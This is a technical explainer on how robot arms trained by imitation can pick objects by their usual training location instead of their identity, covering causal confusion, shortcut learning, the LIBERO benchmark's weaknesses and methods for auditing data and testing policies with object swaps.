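# Agents that rely on object location rather than identity, and how to catch it

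## Choosing an object by where it is or by what it is

Many robot arms now learn their tasks by copying recorded human demonstrations. If an object usually stood in the same spot during training, such an arm can learn to link the request to that spot and reach there whatever the spot now holds. The arm still picks up the right object as long as nothing has moved, so the fault goes unnoticed until someone rearranges the objects. Machine-learning researchers consider this a kind of shortcut learning.

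Take a kitchen shelf with four slots and four jars. Salt stands in slot one, flour in slot two, sugar in slot three and rice in slot four. A person guides the arm through fetching the sugar a few dozen times, and the sugar is in slot three every time. At least two rules account for everything the arm did:

- Go to slot three and take what is there.
- Find the sugar and take it.

| Shelf, slots one to four | "Go to slot three" brings | "Find the sugar" brings |
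|---|---|---|
| Every training episode: salt, flour, **sugar**, rice | sugar | sugar |
| Sugar and salt exchanged: **sugar**, flour, salt, rice | salt | sugar |
| Sugar and rice exchanged: salt, flour, rice, **sugar** | rice | sugar |
| Salt and flour exchanged: flour, salt, **sugar**, rice | sugar | sugar |

In the last row, the shelf has changed but the sugar has not moved, so the rules still select the same object and the rearrangement can't show which rule the agent is using.

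The requested object's *training place* is the position where it stood in the demonstrations. The first rule sends the arm to the training place and the second sends it to the object's current place, so the rules produce different movements exactly when those two places differ. Four jars can stand in 24 orders, and in six of them the sugar is in slot three, its training place. If someone shuffles the jars at random, a robot following the first rule will therefore deliver sugar about one time in four, and it can look as if it mostly needs more practice.

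Under the first rule, the agent decides which object to take using a *location cue*, the place an object usually occupied in training. Under the second, it uses an *identity cue*, information about what an object is, such as its label, shape or colour.

### The two jobs that location does

A good robot still uses location. To fetch the sugar, it has to choose a jar and then move its gripper to that jar. Moving the gripper always requires the jar's current position. The fault arises when the robot uses a past position to choose the jar.

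In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) tested this distinction in simulation. An arm is instructed to grasp one of five objects on a table, and the skill it needs is the same whichever object the instruction names. They score "grasped anything" separately from "grasped the requested object", since an arm can do well on the first and badly on the second.

A robot arm that has learned to reach for slot three, whatever is there, may still use its camera to centre the gripper on the jar it finds. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, suggest that this sort of visual feedback may refine a movement without changing its target. If so, an arm that corrects for a jar standing two centimetres out of place has shown that it uses the camera image, but not that it uses the image to look for sugar.

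Location is sometimes the right cue for choosing an object. "The bowl on the left" picks out a bowl by its position, and if the two bowls are identical, only position can distinguish them. The phrase still refers to the current layout, so if someone carries both bowls to another table, "the left one" means whichever is on the left now. A request for "whatever is in slot three" would make the first jar rule correct and the second wrong. The recorded motions are the same in either case, so the demonstrations alone cannot show which rule the person had in mind. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that the intended rule is in the eye of the beholder. An evaluator therefore has to state what the request meant before concluding that a robot was wrong to rely on location.

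### Policies, demonstrations and shortcuts

A *policy* is the learned function that turns what an agent observes, and any instruction, into actions. *Imitation learning* trains a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. In its simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, each recorded moment becomes a question with a known answer: given this image and this instruction, what did the demonstrator do? Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, give the usual training objective, which in slightly simplified form is

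$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(a,\,o,\,\ell)\sim D}\; \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell)$$

Here *D* is the set of demonstrations, *o* the observation (camera images and the robot's joint positions), *ℓ* the instruction, *a* the action or short run of actions, and *θ* the adjustable numbers in the policy *π*. Training adjusts *θ* to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. The formula has no term for sugar or slots, so two policies that assign the same probabilities to the recorded actions get the same score, even if one has learned to pick "slot three" and the other "sugar". When an imitator mistakes something correlated with the demonstrator's action for its cause, researchers call this *causal confusion*.

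Most of the robot policies discussed here are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and produce arm motions. A VLA is built on a vision-language model, a network pretrained on large collections of images and text. Vision-language models can often find the object in a picture that a phrase names, an ability called *grounding*, and engineers hope that the robot policy inherits it.

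A *shortcut* is a rule that works on the training data because of a correlation that may not hold elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those pictures: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. The network had learned to go by location, which is the same problem as in the jar example.

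*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines shortcut learning in robots more narrowly, as reliance on spurious correlations between actions and task-irrelevant parts of the observation, such as the camera's viewpoint or the background. This definition doesn't fit a jar's slot very well. The paper rightly lists object position as task-relevant, because the arm needs it to move. But the same information is misleading when the robot is choosing which jar to pick up, so the broader definition is more useful here.

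Zhang and colleagues distinguish two shortcuts that can send an arm to the wrong object.

In a **scene shortcut**, the policy recognises the scene and repeats the task usually done there, regardless of the instruction. Suppose every demonstration at a particular shelf fetched the sugar. The sight of the shelf is then enough to predict the whole motion, so a policy using this shortcut brings sugar even when asked for rice.

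In an **instruction shortcut**, the policy uses the instruction, but only to choose a location. It goes to where the named object was during training, even if the object has moved. Suppose the demonstrations covered all four jars, each in its own slot, with the rice in slot four. When asked for rice, the policy reaches for slot four. It brings the rice as long as the jars stay in place, but if someone swaps the rice and the salt, it brings the salt.

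The second shortcut is more misleading in a demonstration. A visitor who asks for four different jars and gets the right one each time will reasonably conclude that the robot understands the request. Swapping the sugar and the salt and then asking for sugar would reveal a fault, but not which shortcut the robot is using, since both lead to slot three.

One arrangement does distinguish all three policies. Suppose sugar is the usual request for the shelf, and salt was in slot one in every demonstration that asked for it. The tester swaps the salt and the flour, then asks for salt. A policy that uses the scene shortcut goes to the sugar in slot three, one that uses the instruction shortcut goes to the flour in slot one, and one that looks for the salt goes to slot two.

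### Why the failure is silent

A dropped jar is obvious, but when a robot takes the wrong jar because of where it stands, the motion looks normal. The arm moves smoothly, the fingers close, and the grasp holds because the jars are similar to grip. Emukpere and colleagues examined the failures in their picking task and describe "smooth and confident grasping motions" toward seemingly arbitrary locations. A sensor in the fingers would register a successful grasp, so somebody has to read the label to catch the error. If the robot is picking medicines, that check should happen before anyone opens the bottle.

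Ordinary test scores don't show which rule a model learned either, because the standard test uses new examples from the same source as the training examples. If the sugar stood in slot three throughout training, it stands in slot three throughout the test, so both rules produce the same motion and pass. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that nobody can tell from the results which rule a model uses as long as the test data resemble the training data in this way. Running more trials doesn't help, because it only measures more precisely how well the arm performs the motion that both rules produce.

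### LIBERO and the models that recur

Much of the evidence on this fault in VLAs comes from variations on one simulated benchmark, LIBERO. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) designed it to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and should not forget the earlier ones. It has 130 tasks for a robot arm, each with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations that human experts recorded by steering the arm.

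Robotics researchers now use LIBERO largely to compare models' scores. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, counted 79 papers that reported LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. Those results usually cover four suites of ten tasks each.

| Suite | What the tasks have in common | What distinguishes one task from another |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | The same set of objects; a bowl goes onto a plate | Which of two identical bowls to take, given its location |
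| Object | Pick up an object and place it | Which object to take |
| Goal | The same objects in the same fixed arrangement | What to do with them |
| Long | Longer tasks from a mixed collection | Objects, arrangements and motions together |

In the Spatial suite, location is the right cue by design, because the two bowls differ only in where they are. The Object suite is meant to require choosing an object by its identity. Yet Zhang and colleagues note that each Object task puts its requested object at one of two fixed positions, so the object's name predicts its place, as "sugar" predicts slot three. In the Goal suite, the objects keep the same arrangement across all ten tasks, so a policy could succeed by associating each instruction with a destination.

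The test episodes do little to separate an object's identity from its location. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the standard evaluation reuses the training tasks, with the same instructions, objects, surroundings and goals. Only the starting positions differ, and by too little to notice by eye. Emukpere and colleagues put the regions in which LIBERO's objects start at two to five centimetres across, so a jar that shifts by that much is still in slot three.

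LIBERO's simulator checks whether the named object has ended up where the instruction specified, so it would count moving the wrong jar as a failure. But the standard scenes never put a wrong jar in the familiar place, so an agent that chooses by location can still pass. LIBERO-PRO, an extended version of the benchmark, changes positions, objects, instructions, tasks and surroundings.

A high score on the standard suites is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent chooses objects by identity or by location. Jiang and colleagues compare it with passing a written driving test, which a person can do by memorising the answer key. Passing is no evidence that someone can drive, though many people who pass drive well.

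A handful of models come up again and again in this literature:

- **OpenVLA.** *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an openly released model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which learned from 970,000 robot demonstrations.
- **SmolVLA.** Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025), in *SmolVLA*, present a much smaller open model that learned from demonstrations contributed by hobbyists and laboratories, and that a single graphics processor can train.
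- **π0.** *π0* (2024) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that joins a pretrained vision-language model to an "action expert", a component that generates continuous motion and can control a robot up to 50 times a second.
- **π0.5.** This successor, the work of Black and colleagues at the same company, adds training data from other robots and from the web, and first predicts a subtask in words ("pick up the plate") before it predicts the motion.
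- **GR00T.** *GR00T N1* (2025) presents NVIDIA's open model for humanoid robots and other arms, with 2.2 billion parameters in its released version.

The π family has since grown: Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a newer member.

Zhang and colleagues tested six VLAs, including SmolVLA, π0, π0.5 and a later version of OpenVLA, on what amounts to the jar exchange. In five tasks from the Object suite, they swapped the requested object with another, kept the instruction the same, and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six models closed it at the requested object's training location, where a different object now stood, in 796 of 800 episodes. The sixth, π0.5, usually went there too, but sometimes reached the requested object in its new place.

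## Why imitation learning can pick the wrong cue

Those five models had learned from correct demonstrations, in which the recorded arm always took the object that the instruction named. A model can still learn the wrong rule from such demonstrations. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) named this problem and explained how it happens, using a car as their example.

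Suppose two neural networks of identical design learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. Network A receives the whole camera picture, which shows the windscreen and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network B receives the same picture with the dashboard blacked out. Both networks reproduce the recorded driving closely, but on the road B drives well and A doesn't, because A has learned to brake when the light is on.

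In the recordings, that rule is nearly always right, because braking lasts for many frames of video and the light is on in almost all of them. Once A is driving, though, the light comes on only if A brakes. Since A brakes only if the light is already on, it doesn't brake, even for a pedestrian in the road.

A had more information than B and drove worse. De Haan and colleagues treat that combination as the telltale symptom of causal confusion.

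### Seeing the light on and switching it on

At each moment *t*, the driver sees a state $X^t$, made up of several variables (the pedestrian, the brake light and so on), and takes an action $A^t$. Some of the variables influence the action, and the rest are *nuisance variables*. All of them also depend on what happened a moment earlier, $Z^t = [X^{t-1}, A^{t-1}]$, which is the previous state and the previous action together. If an arrow means "influences", the part of the causal diagram that matters here is

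$$A^t \;\leftarrow\; X^t_{\text{pedestrian}} \;\leftarrow\; Z^t \;\rightarrow\; X^t_{\text{light}}$$

The light and the action are correlated in the recordings because both depend on the previous moment, even though no arrow runs from the light to the action. The pedestrian who was in the road then is still there now, and the braking that began then has switched on the light. A common influence like $Z^t$ is called a *confounder*.

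Distinguishing between observing a value and setting it helps separate causes from nuisance variables. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a farm sprinkler. The season affects both how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and both make the pavement slippery. If a farmer looks up the days when the sprinkler happened to run for ten minutes, the sample over-represents certain seasons, and so certain amounts of rain. By setting the sprinkler to ten minutes whatever the season, the farmer can learn the effect of the sprinkler itself. The probability of slipperiness *s* given an observed duration *d* is written $p(s \mid d)$. When the farmer sets the duration, the probability is written $p(s \mid do(d))$.

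In the car, $p(A^t \mid X^t)$ describes what the driver does when the light is on, which is usually braking. The distribution $p(A^t \mid do(X^t))$ describes what the driver would do if a mechanic wired the light on, in which case the driver would ignore it. An *intervention* sets one factor by hand while holding the others fixed. Swapping the sugar and the salt while keeping the request the same is also an intervention.

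De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy that correctly predicts the expert's response to every intervention on the state must depend on the true causes. Behavioural cloning fits only $p(A^t \mid X^t)$.

Demonstrations held back from training don't reveal the mistake, because the light is also on in those when the driver is braking. The link weakens only when the network's own actions start to determine its input.

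Closer statistical analysis of the recordings doesn't necessarily help either. In one simulated task, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each variable gave about the expert's action once the previous state and action were known. The two true causes gave 0.013 and 0.019 bits, and the nuisance variable gave 0.027. None of them looked like a cause, because the previous state almost determined the current one, which therefore added little information.

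### More information, worse performance

The car example is a thought experiment. In real training runs, de Haan and colleagues added a nuisance variable to familiar control tasks, including MountainCar (a car rocks back and forth to get out of a valley), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the video game Pong.

In the "confounded" version of each task, the policy could also see the expert's previous action, given as an extra input number in MountainCar and Hopper and as a digit printed on the screen in Pong. In the "original" version, random noise replaced the extra number, and the Pong screen was unmodified. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

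All the policies reached nearly zero error on held-out demonstrations. When run in the environment, the original policies approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew. The confounded policies needed many more demonstrations to do so, or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy played worse than the original even though it predicted held-out actions more accurately.

These experiments show that the failure can happen, but the experimenters had planted the misleading cue. They turned to a driving study for a case where nobody had planted one. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, using 2.5 million frames of driving by the game's own navigation system as demonstrations. The networks saw the road ahead and a map-like view from above. In some versions,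 this view also showed the path the car had just taken. If the car got stuck for 30 seconds, the game's driver took over.

| Input | Perplexity on held-out driving | Average distance between takeovers | Takeovers per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the expert's actions, so lower is better. With history, the network predicted the expert better but drove little more than half as far between takeovers. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but a second pair of networks, whose overhead view always had north at the top, showed the same pattern. Adding history lowered their perplexity from 0.969 to 0.853 and their distance between takeovers from 235.85 to 96.70. Wang and colleagues attributed the result to behavioural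 cloning's tendency to overfit the expert's data. The causal interpretation came from de Haan and colleagues.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) disputes that interpretation. It argues that true confounding requires a hidden common influence, whereas the learner in these experiments could observe all the variables. It also argues that plain behavioural cloning would find the right policy if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a flexible enough network. The paper attributes the failure to *covariate shift*, in which the policy's mistakes lead it into situations that are rare in the demonstrations, where it makes more mistakes. For example, if a driving policy brakes by mistake, its next input shows that the car has just braked, so it brakes again.

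The dispute is partly about the word "causal", since both accounts predict that the car gets stuck. But the condition that the data cover every situation matters for the jars. If the sugar was in slot three in every demonstration, even a million demonstrations would include no example of fetching it from slot one.

### The search for the right inputs

If the trouble is that the policy uses inputs it should ignore, one remedy is to find out which inputs those are and hide them. With *n* inputs, each either visible or hidden, there are $2^n$ possible combinations, or masks. Training a separate policy for each would soon become impossible, so de Haan and colleagues train one network that covers them all:

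1. **Draw a random mask.** The mask *G* is a list of *n* ones and zeros, with a one for each input the network may use. For three inputs there are eight masks.
2. **Train the network on the masked input.** The network computes $f_\phi([X \odot G,\, G])$, where *φ* stands for its adjustable numbers and $\odot$ multiplies each input by its entry in the mask, so hidden inputs become zero. The network also receives *G* itself, which distinguishes a hidden input from one that happens to be zero. Training then proceeds as in ordinary behavioural cloning, with new masks drawn throughout.
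3. **Choose a mask by intervention.** One way is through trial runs: pick a mask, let the resulting policy attempt the task, and record the total reward. The other is to ask the expert. The algorithm collects states in which the differently masked policies disagree most, the expert labels them with the right action, and each mask gets a score for how well its policy matches.
4. **Narrow the search.** A linear regression on the scores gives each input a weight, roughly the benefit of leaving it visible. Masks with a higher predicted score come up more often in the next round, and the best one wins at the end.

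The regression makes the search feasible. For Pong, the method used 30 inputs, which allow more than a billion masks, but the regression has to fit only 30 weights.

The method worked well in these small settings. In MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial runs closed most of the gap between the confounded and original versions. In Pong, the chosen mask kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the printed digit. Trial runs worked for the video games, but asking the expert did not. Trial runs require a way to score each attempt, which for a robot picking items from shelves could mean having a person check labels.

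### Why masks do not carry over to camera images

The method needs each input to describe one thing. A camera supplies pixels, and no single pixel represents the location of the sugar. The jar's location is determined by which pixels show it, so hiding those pixels to remove the location also hides the label.

For the video games, de Haan and colleagues first trained another network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, encouraging each number to capture a separate factor. To test how much this separation mattered, they also mixed the inputs of MountainCar. The reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

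In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that this separation isn't strictly necessary. Their method, Causal-ACT, masks the features that a standard image network extracts from the camera picture. They tested it on a simulated two-armed robot that picks up a red cube with one arm and passes it to the other. Six other cubes stood in fixed positions during training but were absent from the test. Without them, an ordinary policy's success rate fell from 89% to 23%, while Causal-ACT succeeded 82% of the time.

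That is encouraging for dealing with background clutter. But the image network produces 153,600 features, so the search can try only a tiny share of the possible masks, and even a random mask achieved 48%. The task also had only one object to fetch, so the policy never had to choose between objects.

Even if a network did isolate "location of the sugar" as a single number, masking that number would leave the arm unable to reach the jar. Masking removes an input from everything the robot uses it for, but the fault is only in how the robot chooses the jar.

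### Copied actions, varied starts and learned rewards

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, point out that every experiment by de Haan and colleagues used the previous action as the misleading cue. They call a policy that relies on that cue a *copycat*. For example, a recording might show a driver waiting at a red light and setting off when it turns green. A policy that repeats the previous action matches the recording at every moment except when the driver sets off, but when the policy drives, it stays at the light forever.

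In six simulated control tasks, Wen and colleagues found that the imitators' next actions were easier to predict from their past actions than the expert's were. As a remedy, they trained a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal summary of its observations, and trained the policy to make that prediction fail. In Hopper, this raised the average reward from 293 to 1,086, against the expert's 1,780. They had not yet found a significant improvement with camera images.

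A blunter solution is to show the policy only the current moment. *BPP* (2026), which proposes giving robots selected moments from their past, notes that most high-performing robot policies still do this and that adding history often hurts. Leaving out the past makes copying harder, but a policy can still reach for slot three using only a single picture and a request.

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) showed how to choose which inputs to mask without trial runs or further questions to the expert. Their method randomizes the starting state before each demonstration. At the first step there is no previous action for a cue such as a brake light to reflect, so the cue is unrelated to how the starting state was set. The algorithm keeps an input only if some part of the starting state is statistically linked both to that input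 and to the expert's next few actions. On two simulated tasks, the resulting policies performed nearly as well as policies whose misleading cue the researchers had masked by hand, though a gap remained on one task.

This method still needs separable inputs. For the jars, it would also keep the sugar's position visible, which is correct because the demonstrator's motion depends on that position.

Causal confusion also affects learned reward functions, which score a robot's behaviour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward functions on 52,326 comparisons between pairs of attempts. On three simulated tasks, the learned functions gave the better of two unseen attempts the higher score 93% to 98% of the time. But robots trained to maximise these scores succeeded in only 10%, 60% and 1% of attempts, compared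 with 83%, 99% and 97% for robots trained on the true reward.

The 60% came from a task in which a robot had to feed a person with a spoon. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so the learned function gave a higher score the further the spoon moved in that direction. As a result, the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls such errors *reward confusion*. This error resembles the jar problem because it comes from a regularity in where things were during training.

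### How an object's place differs from a brake light

The brake light is an effect of the action, but the sugar's location was a cause of the recorded motion. The jar was already in slot three before the arm moved, and the demonstrator reached there because that was where the sugar stood. An object's usual place is correlated with its name, but slot three was connected with the word "sugar" only because someone had stocked the shelf that way.

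Covering the dashboard fixes the car's driving policy because the good policy needs fewer inputs than the bad one. With the jars, the good policy needs more, since the arm has to combine the request with the current image to choose correctly, while a policy with the instruction shortcut can choose its target from the request alone. Methods that direct a policy's attention with human gaze or markers on the image try to improve how it uses the image rather than hide inputs. *GABRIL* (2025), a gaze method, addresses confusion about what matters in an image but does not address the copycat problem.

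The car's mistake shows up as soon as the network drives, because its own actions break the link between the light and the need to brake. The arm's mistake is harder to notice, because nothing the arm does on an unchanged shelf breaks the link between "sugar" and slot three. The gap between good predictions and bad performance that would reveal the mistake does not appear until somebody moves a jar.

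### Two policies that fit the same demonstrations

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, explain why the training objective of current VLAs can fail to separate the two jar rules. They begin with what the demonstrations make predictable. Let *T* be the task, *ℓ* the instruction and *s* the observed scene. The conditional entropy $H(T \mid x)$ is the uncertainty about the task that remains after seeing a cue *x*. In most of the LIBERO training data,

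$$H(T \mid \ell) \approx 0, \qquad H(T \mid s) \approx 0$$

If people ask for each of the four jars equally often, there are two bits of uncertainty about the task before anyone speaks, and hearing "sugar" removes both. If the robot only ever fetched sugar from this shelf, seeing the shelf would also leave no uncertainty, making the scene shortcut possible. The Goal suite is an exception because its ten tasks share one scene. If those tasks are equally common, seeing the scene leaves about 3.3 bits of uncertainty, and only the instruction identifies the task.

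There's nothing wrong with $H(T \mid \ell) \approx 0$ in itself, since an instruction is supposed to identify the task. It becomes a problem when the demonstrations of each task also follow nearly the same path. Two quite different policies then fit:

$$\pi_{\text{ground}}(a \mid s, \ell) = \pi\big(a \mid g(s, r(\ell))\big), \qquad \pi_{\text{lookup}}(a \mid s, \ell) = \pi\big(a \mid k(\ell)\big)$$

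In the grounded policy, $r(\ell)$ is the thing the instruction refers to, such as the sugar, and the action *a* depends on $g(s, r(\ell))$, which is that thing as found in the current scene. In the lookup policy, $k(\ell)$ is the training instruction most similar to the current one, and the action comes from the motions paired with it. This is the purest form of the instruction shortcut, because the scene *s* doesn't appear on the right-hand side.

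Both π0.5 and the version of GR00T that Chen and colleagues tested learn their motions by *flow matching*, which turns random noise into an action in small steps. Training takes a recorded action *a*, some random noise $a_0$ and a time *t* between 0 and 1, and blends them into $a_t = (1-t)a_0 + ta$. At *t* = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at *t* = 1 it is the recorded action. The network receives the blend, the time, the scene and the instruction, and has to predict $a - a_0$, the direction from the noise to the action. Its prediction is called a velocity. The velocity with the smallest average squared error is the average of that direction over all the recorded actions and noise that fit what the network received. For *t* below 1, this works out as

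$$v^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\,a \mid s, \ell, a_t, t\,] - a_t}{1 - t}$$

Here $v^*$ is the optimal velocity, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average of the recorded actions that are consistent with what stands after the bar.

Now take the extreme case in which an instruction always came with exactly the same motion, $a_\ell$. The average is then $a_\ell$ itself, and the formula reduces to

$$v^* = \frac{a_\ell - a_t}{1 - t}$$

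The optimal velocity no longer depends on the scene. One policy may get $a_\ell$ by finding the sugar in the picture, and another by associating "sugar" with slot three. Both predict the optimal velocity, so they have the same training error, and further training on these demonstrations favours neither.

In real demonstrations, people's movements vary and the objects' starting positions differ by a few centimetres, so the equality is only approximate. The picture then helps to predict small differences in the motion, which would explain why an arm can centre its gripper precisely on the wrong jar.

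The argument shows that the objective permits the lookup policy, but not that a network will learn it. Chen and colleagues present the lookup as an idealisation, since the internal states of real models depend on both vision and language. A model's pretraining or design might lead it to learn grounding instead, and only a test of its behaviour can show whether it has.

Demonstrations with the sugar in other slots would separate a policy that locates the sugar in the image from one that only looks up a motion for each instruction, provided the image shows where the sugar is. The same instruction would then go with several motions. The lookup policy could reproduce the mix of motions but not match the motion to the current shelf, so its training error would rise. Counterfactual training deliberately supplies such demonstrations.

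More demonstrations of the old arrangement should help much less. Chen and colleagues tested this by increasing the share of the original LIBERO demonstrations used in training from 25% to 100%, while keeping the number of training steps fixed. In every suite, success with swapped positions or a changed task remained at least 34 percentage points below success on the familiar tasks.

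## Checking the training data and the benchmark first

Before testing any policy, an evaluator can check whether the training data and benchmark would let a policy succeed using object location alone. The simplest check uses only the recorded names and positions of the objects, and the most demanding one involves training a small model that receives no text. A swap test is needed to determine whether a particular policy succeeds this way.

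### How well the name predicts the place

The check requires a record, for every demonstration, of which object the instruction named and where that object stood at the start. A simulator stores both. For recordings of a real arm, someone may have to mark the object in the first frame.

The *mutual information* between the name *N* and the place *P* is the uncertainty about the place before anyone names an object, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

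$$I(N;P) = H(P) - H(P \mid N)$$

Suppose people ask for the four jars equally often, and each jar has its own usual slot. Before anyone speaks, the requested jar could be in any of four slots, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. If each jar stands in its usual slot 70% of the time and in each of the others 10% of the time, the uncertainty that remains after hearing the name is

$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 3 \times 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 1.36 \text{ bits}$$

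and the mutual information is about 0.64 bits. A lookup that always goes to the named jar's usual slot gives a second, more tangible number.

| Where the jars stood | Mutual information | Lookup finds the right jar |
|---|---|---|
| Always in the usual slot | 2 bits | 100% |
| 70% in the usual slot, 10% in each other slot | 0.64 bits | 70% |
| Fully shuffled | 0 bits | 25% |

Moving the jars in 30% of the demonstrations removes two thirds of the information, but the lookup is still right 70% of the time. Both numbers are worth reporting, because the reduction in information alone makes the repair sound more thorough than it is.

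The information that an object's name carries about its position also needs to be compared with $H(P)$, its maximum. If ten objects share two positions, five at each, the name carries only 1 bit, half the figure for the unshuffled jars. But looking up the position by name still gives the right answer every time, because $H(P)$ is also 1 bit.

Small samples can inflate the result because they show some correlation by chance. With 40 demonstrations of fully shuffled jars, the calculation gives about 0.16 bits on average. Shuffling the recorded names among the episodes many times, and recalculating each time, shows how much to expect from chance. Dividing the table into cells that are too small can also inflate the result. Positions are continuous, so some division is needed, but if no two of the 40 episodes share a cell, the result is 2 bits even for shuffled jars. Cells about as wide as an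 object are a reasonable start.

The same records can show whether the conditions for a scene shortcut are present. The relevant number is $H(\ell \mid v)$, the uncertainty about the instruction *ℓ* that remains after seeing the picture *v*. If 90% of the requests at a shelf are for sugar and the other three jars share the rest equally, $H(\ell \mid v)$ is about 0.63 bits. *APT* (2026) proves that the training loss of the best policy that ignores the instruction exceeds that of the best policy that uses it by at most $H(\ell \mid v)$. When the scene fully determines the request, the difference is zero.

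Hiding the instructions may also make only a small difference to the training loss when the data is varied. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two large collections of real-robot demonstrations with the instructions hidden. Its loss reached 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the model that had the instructions.

### How far the objects move

Dividing the table into cells hides how much an object moves within a cell. Bhatia, Allada and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, measure this with the *placement radius*, the radius of the smallest disc that holds all of an object's start positions in a task:

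$$R_t(o) = \min_{c}\,\max_{s \in S_t} \lVert x_t^o(s) - c \rVert$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of start states for task *t*, $x_t^o(s)$ is the position of object *o* in state *s*, and *c* is the centre of the disc. If the radius is 1 cm, an arm that always reaches for the centre never misses by more than 1 cm. If an object's start positions cover a whole 5 cm by 5 cm square, the radius is about 3.5 cm.

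The audit, posted in August 2026, applied this to LIBERO. Bhatia and colleagues compared the start region declared for the requested object in each task file with the 50 ready-made start states that the benchmark provides for testing each task.

| Suite | Side of declared region (mean) | Spread in the shipped states | Placement radius, mean (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 2.0 cm | 2.9 cm | 2.15 cm (1.49–4.49) |
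| Goal | 2.0 cm | 3.0 cm | 1.48 cm (0.00–2.48) |
| Long | 5.0 cm | 4.9 cm | 3.10 cm (2.85–3.28) |
| Object | 5.0 cm | 0.0–1.9 cm | 0.30 cm (0.00–1.17) |

The radii are for the objects that distinguish one task from another, such as the soup or the ketchup. In six of the ten Object tasks, the requested object always starts at the same point, apart from a rounding difference in the last digit. The starting position of the basket that receives it varies more, with a radius of 1.67 to 1.98 cm. Across the ten tasks, the requested objects occupy two table positions, 22.1 cm apart, with five tasks at each.

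Some of the contrast between suites is intentional, because the Spatial suite has to vary the bowl's position and the Object suite doesn't need to vary positions. But the Object task files declare a 5 cm region that the shipped states don't use, which looks like a mistake in generating the files.

To find out whether the mistake matters, Bhatia and colleagues ran a paired trial on one task, putting a can of alphabet soup in the basket. They drew new positions for the soup from its declared square and left everything else in the start states unchanged. The same hand-programmed controller did all the picking and placing. Only the source of its target positions differed:

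- **Lookup.** The controller received the average shipped positions of the soup and the basket for that task number, with no image and no instruction.
- **Learned.** A small trained model predicted the positions.
- **True position.** The controller received the actual positions once, at the start of the episode.

| Source of the target positions | Success on shipped states | Success on redrawn states |
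|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 25 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Learned | 19 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| True position | 10 of 10 | 30 of 30 |

With the redrawn positions, the lookup failed 17 trials that it had passed before and passed 2 that it had failed, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0007). The arm could handle the new positions, since the same controller succeeded in all 30 trials when given the true positions. The five failures on the shipped states probably came from the basket, because the soup was exactly at the position the lookup gave.

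The result for the learned model is inconclusive (p = 0.18). Even a clear drop could have meant only that the new positions were unfamiliar to the model.

The shipped states let a blind lookup pass this task most of the time. The researchers tested only one task and one controller, using a lookup they wrote themselves, and they say they have not shown a trained policy exploiting the defect.

Other results suggest that trained policies don't rely on memorising the exact test positions. Jiang and colleagues redrew LIBERO's start states with the same generator and ran three policies for 10,000 episodes each. Success rates changed by less than one percentage point. *HINT-WAM* (2026), which trained a policy on 90 LIBERO tasks, reports 80.94% success on random placements and 78.88% on the fixed test placements. But these results aren't evidence against a learned rule such as "go to slot three",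 because the new arrangements came from the same tasks and never put a different object in the requested object's place.

A lookup fails only when the radius is large enough. Bhatia and colleagues shifted the lookup's grasping point by a set distance on two tasks, with ten trials at each distance. On one task, successes fell from 10 to 9 at 1 cm, 5 at 2 cm and none at 4 cm. On the soup task, they fell from 6 to 5, 4 and none at the same distances. That is too few trials to set a pass mark, and the radius needed will differ with the object and the gripper. A policy that uses its camera to centre the gripper should tolerate larger shifts.

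A single stray start can dominate the radius. If an object starts at the same point 49 times and 20 cm away once, its radius is 10 cm, although a lookup would be right 98% of the time. The name-and-place calculation would still show that the object's name predicts its location.

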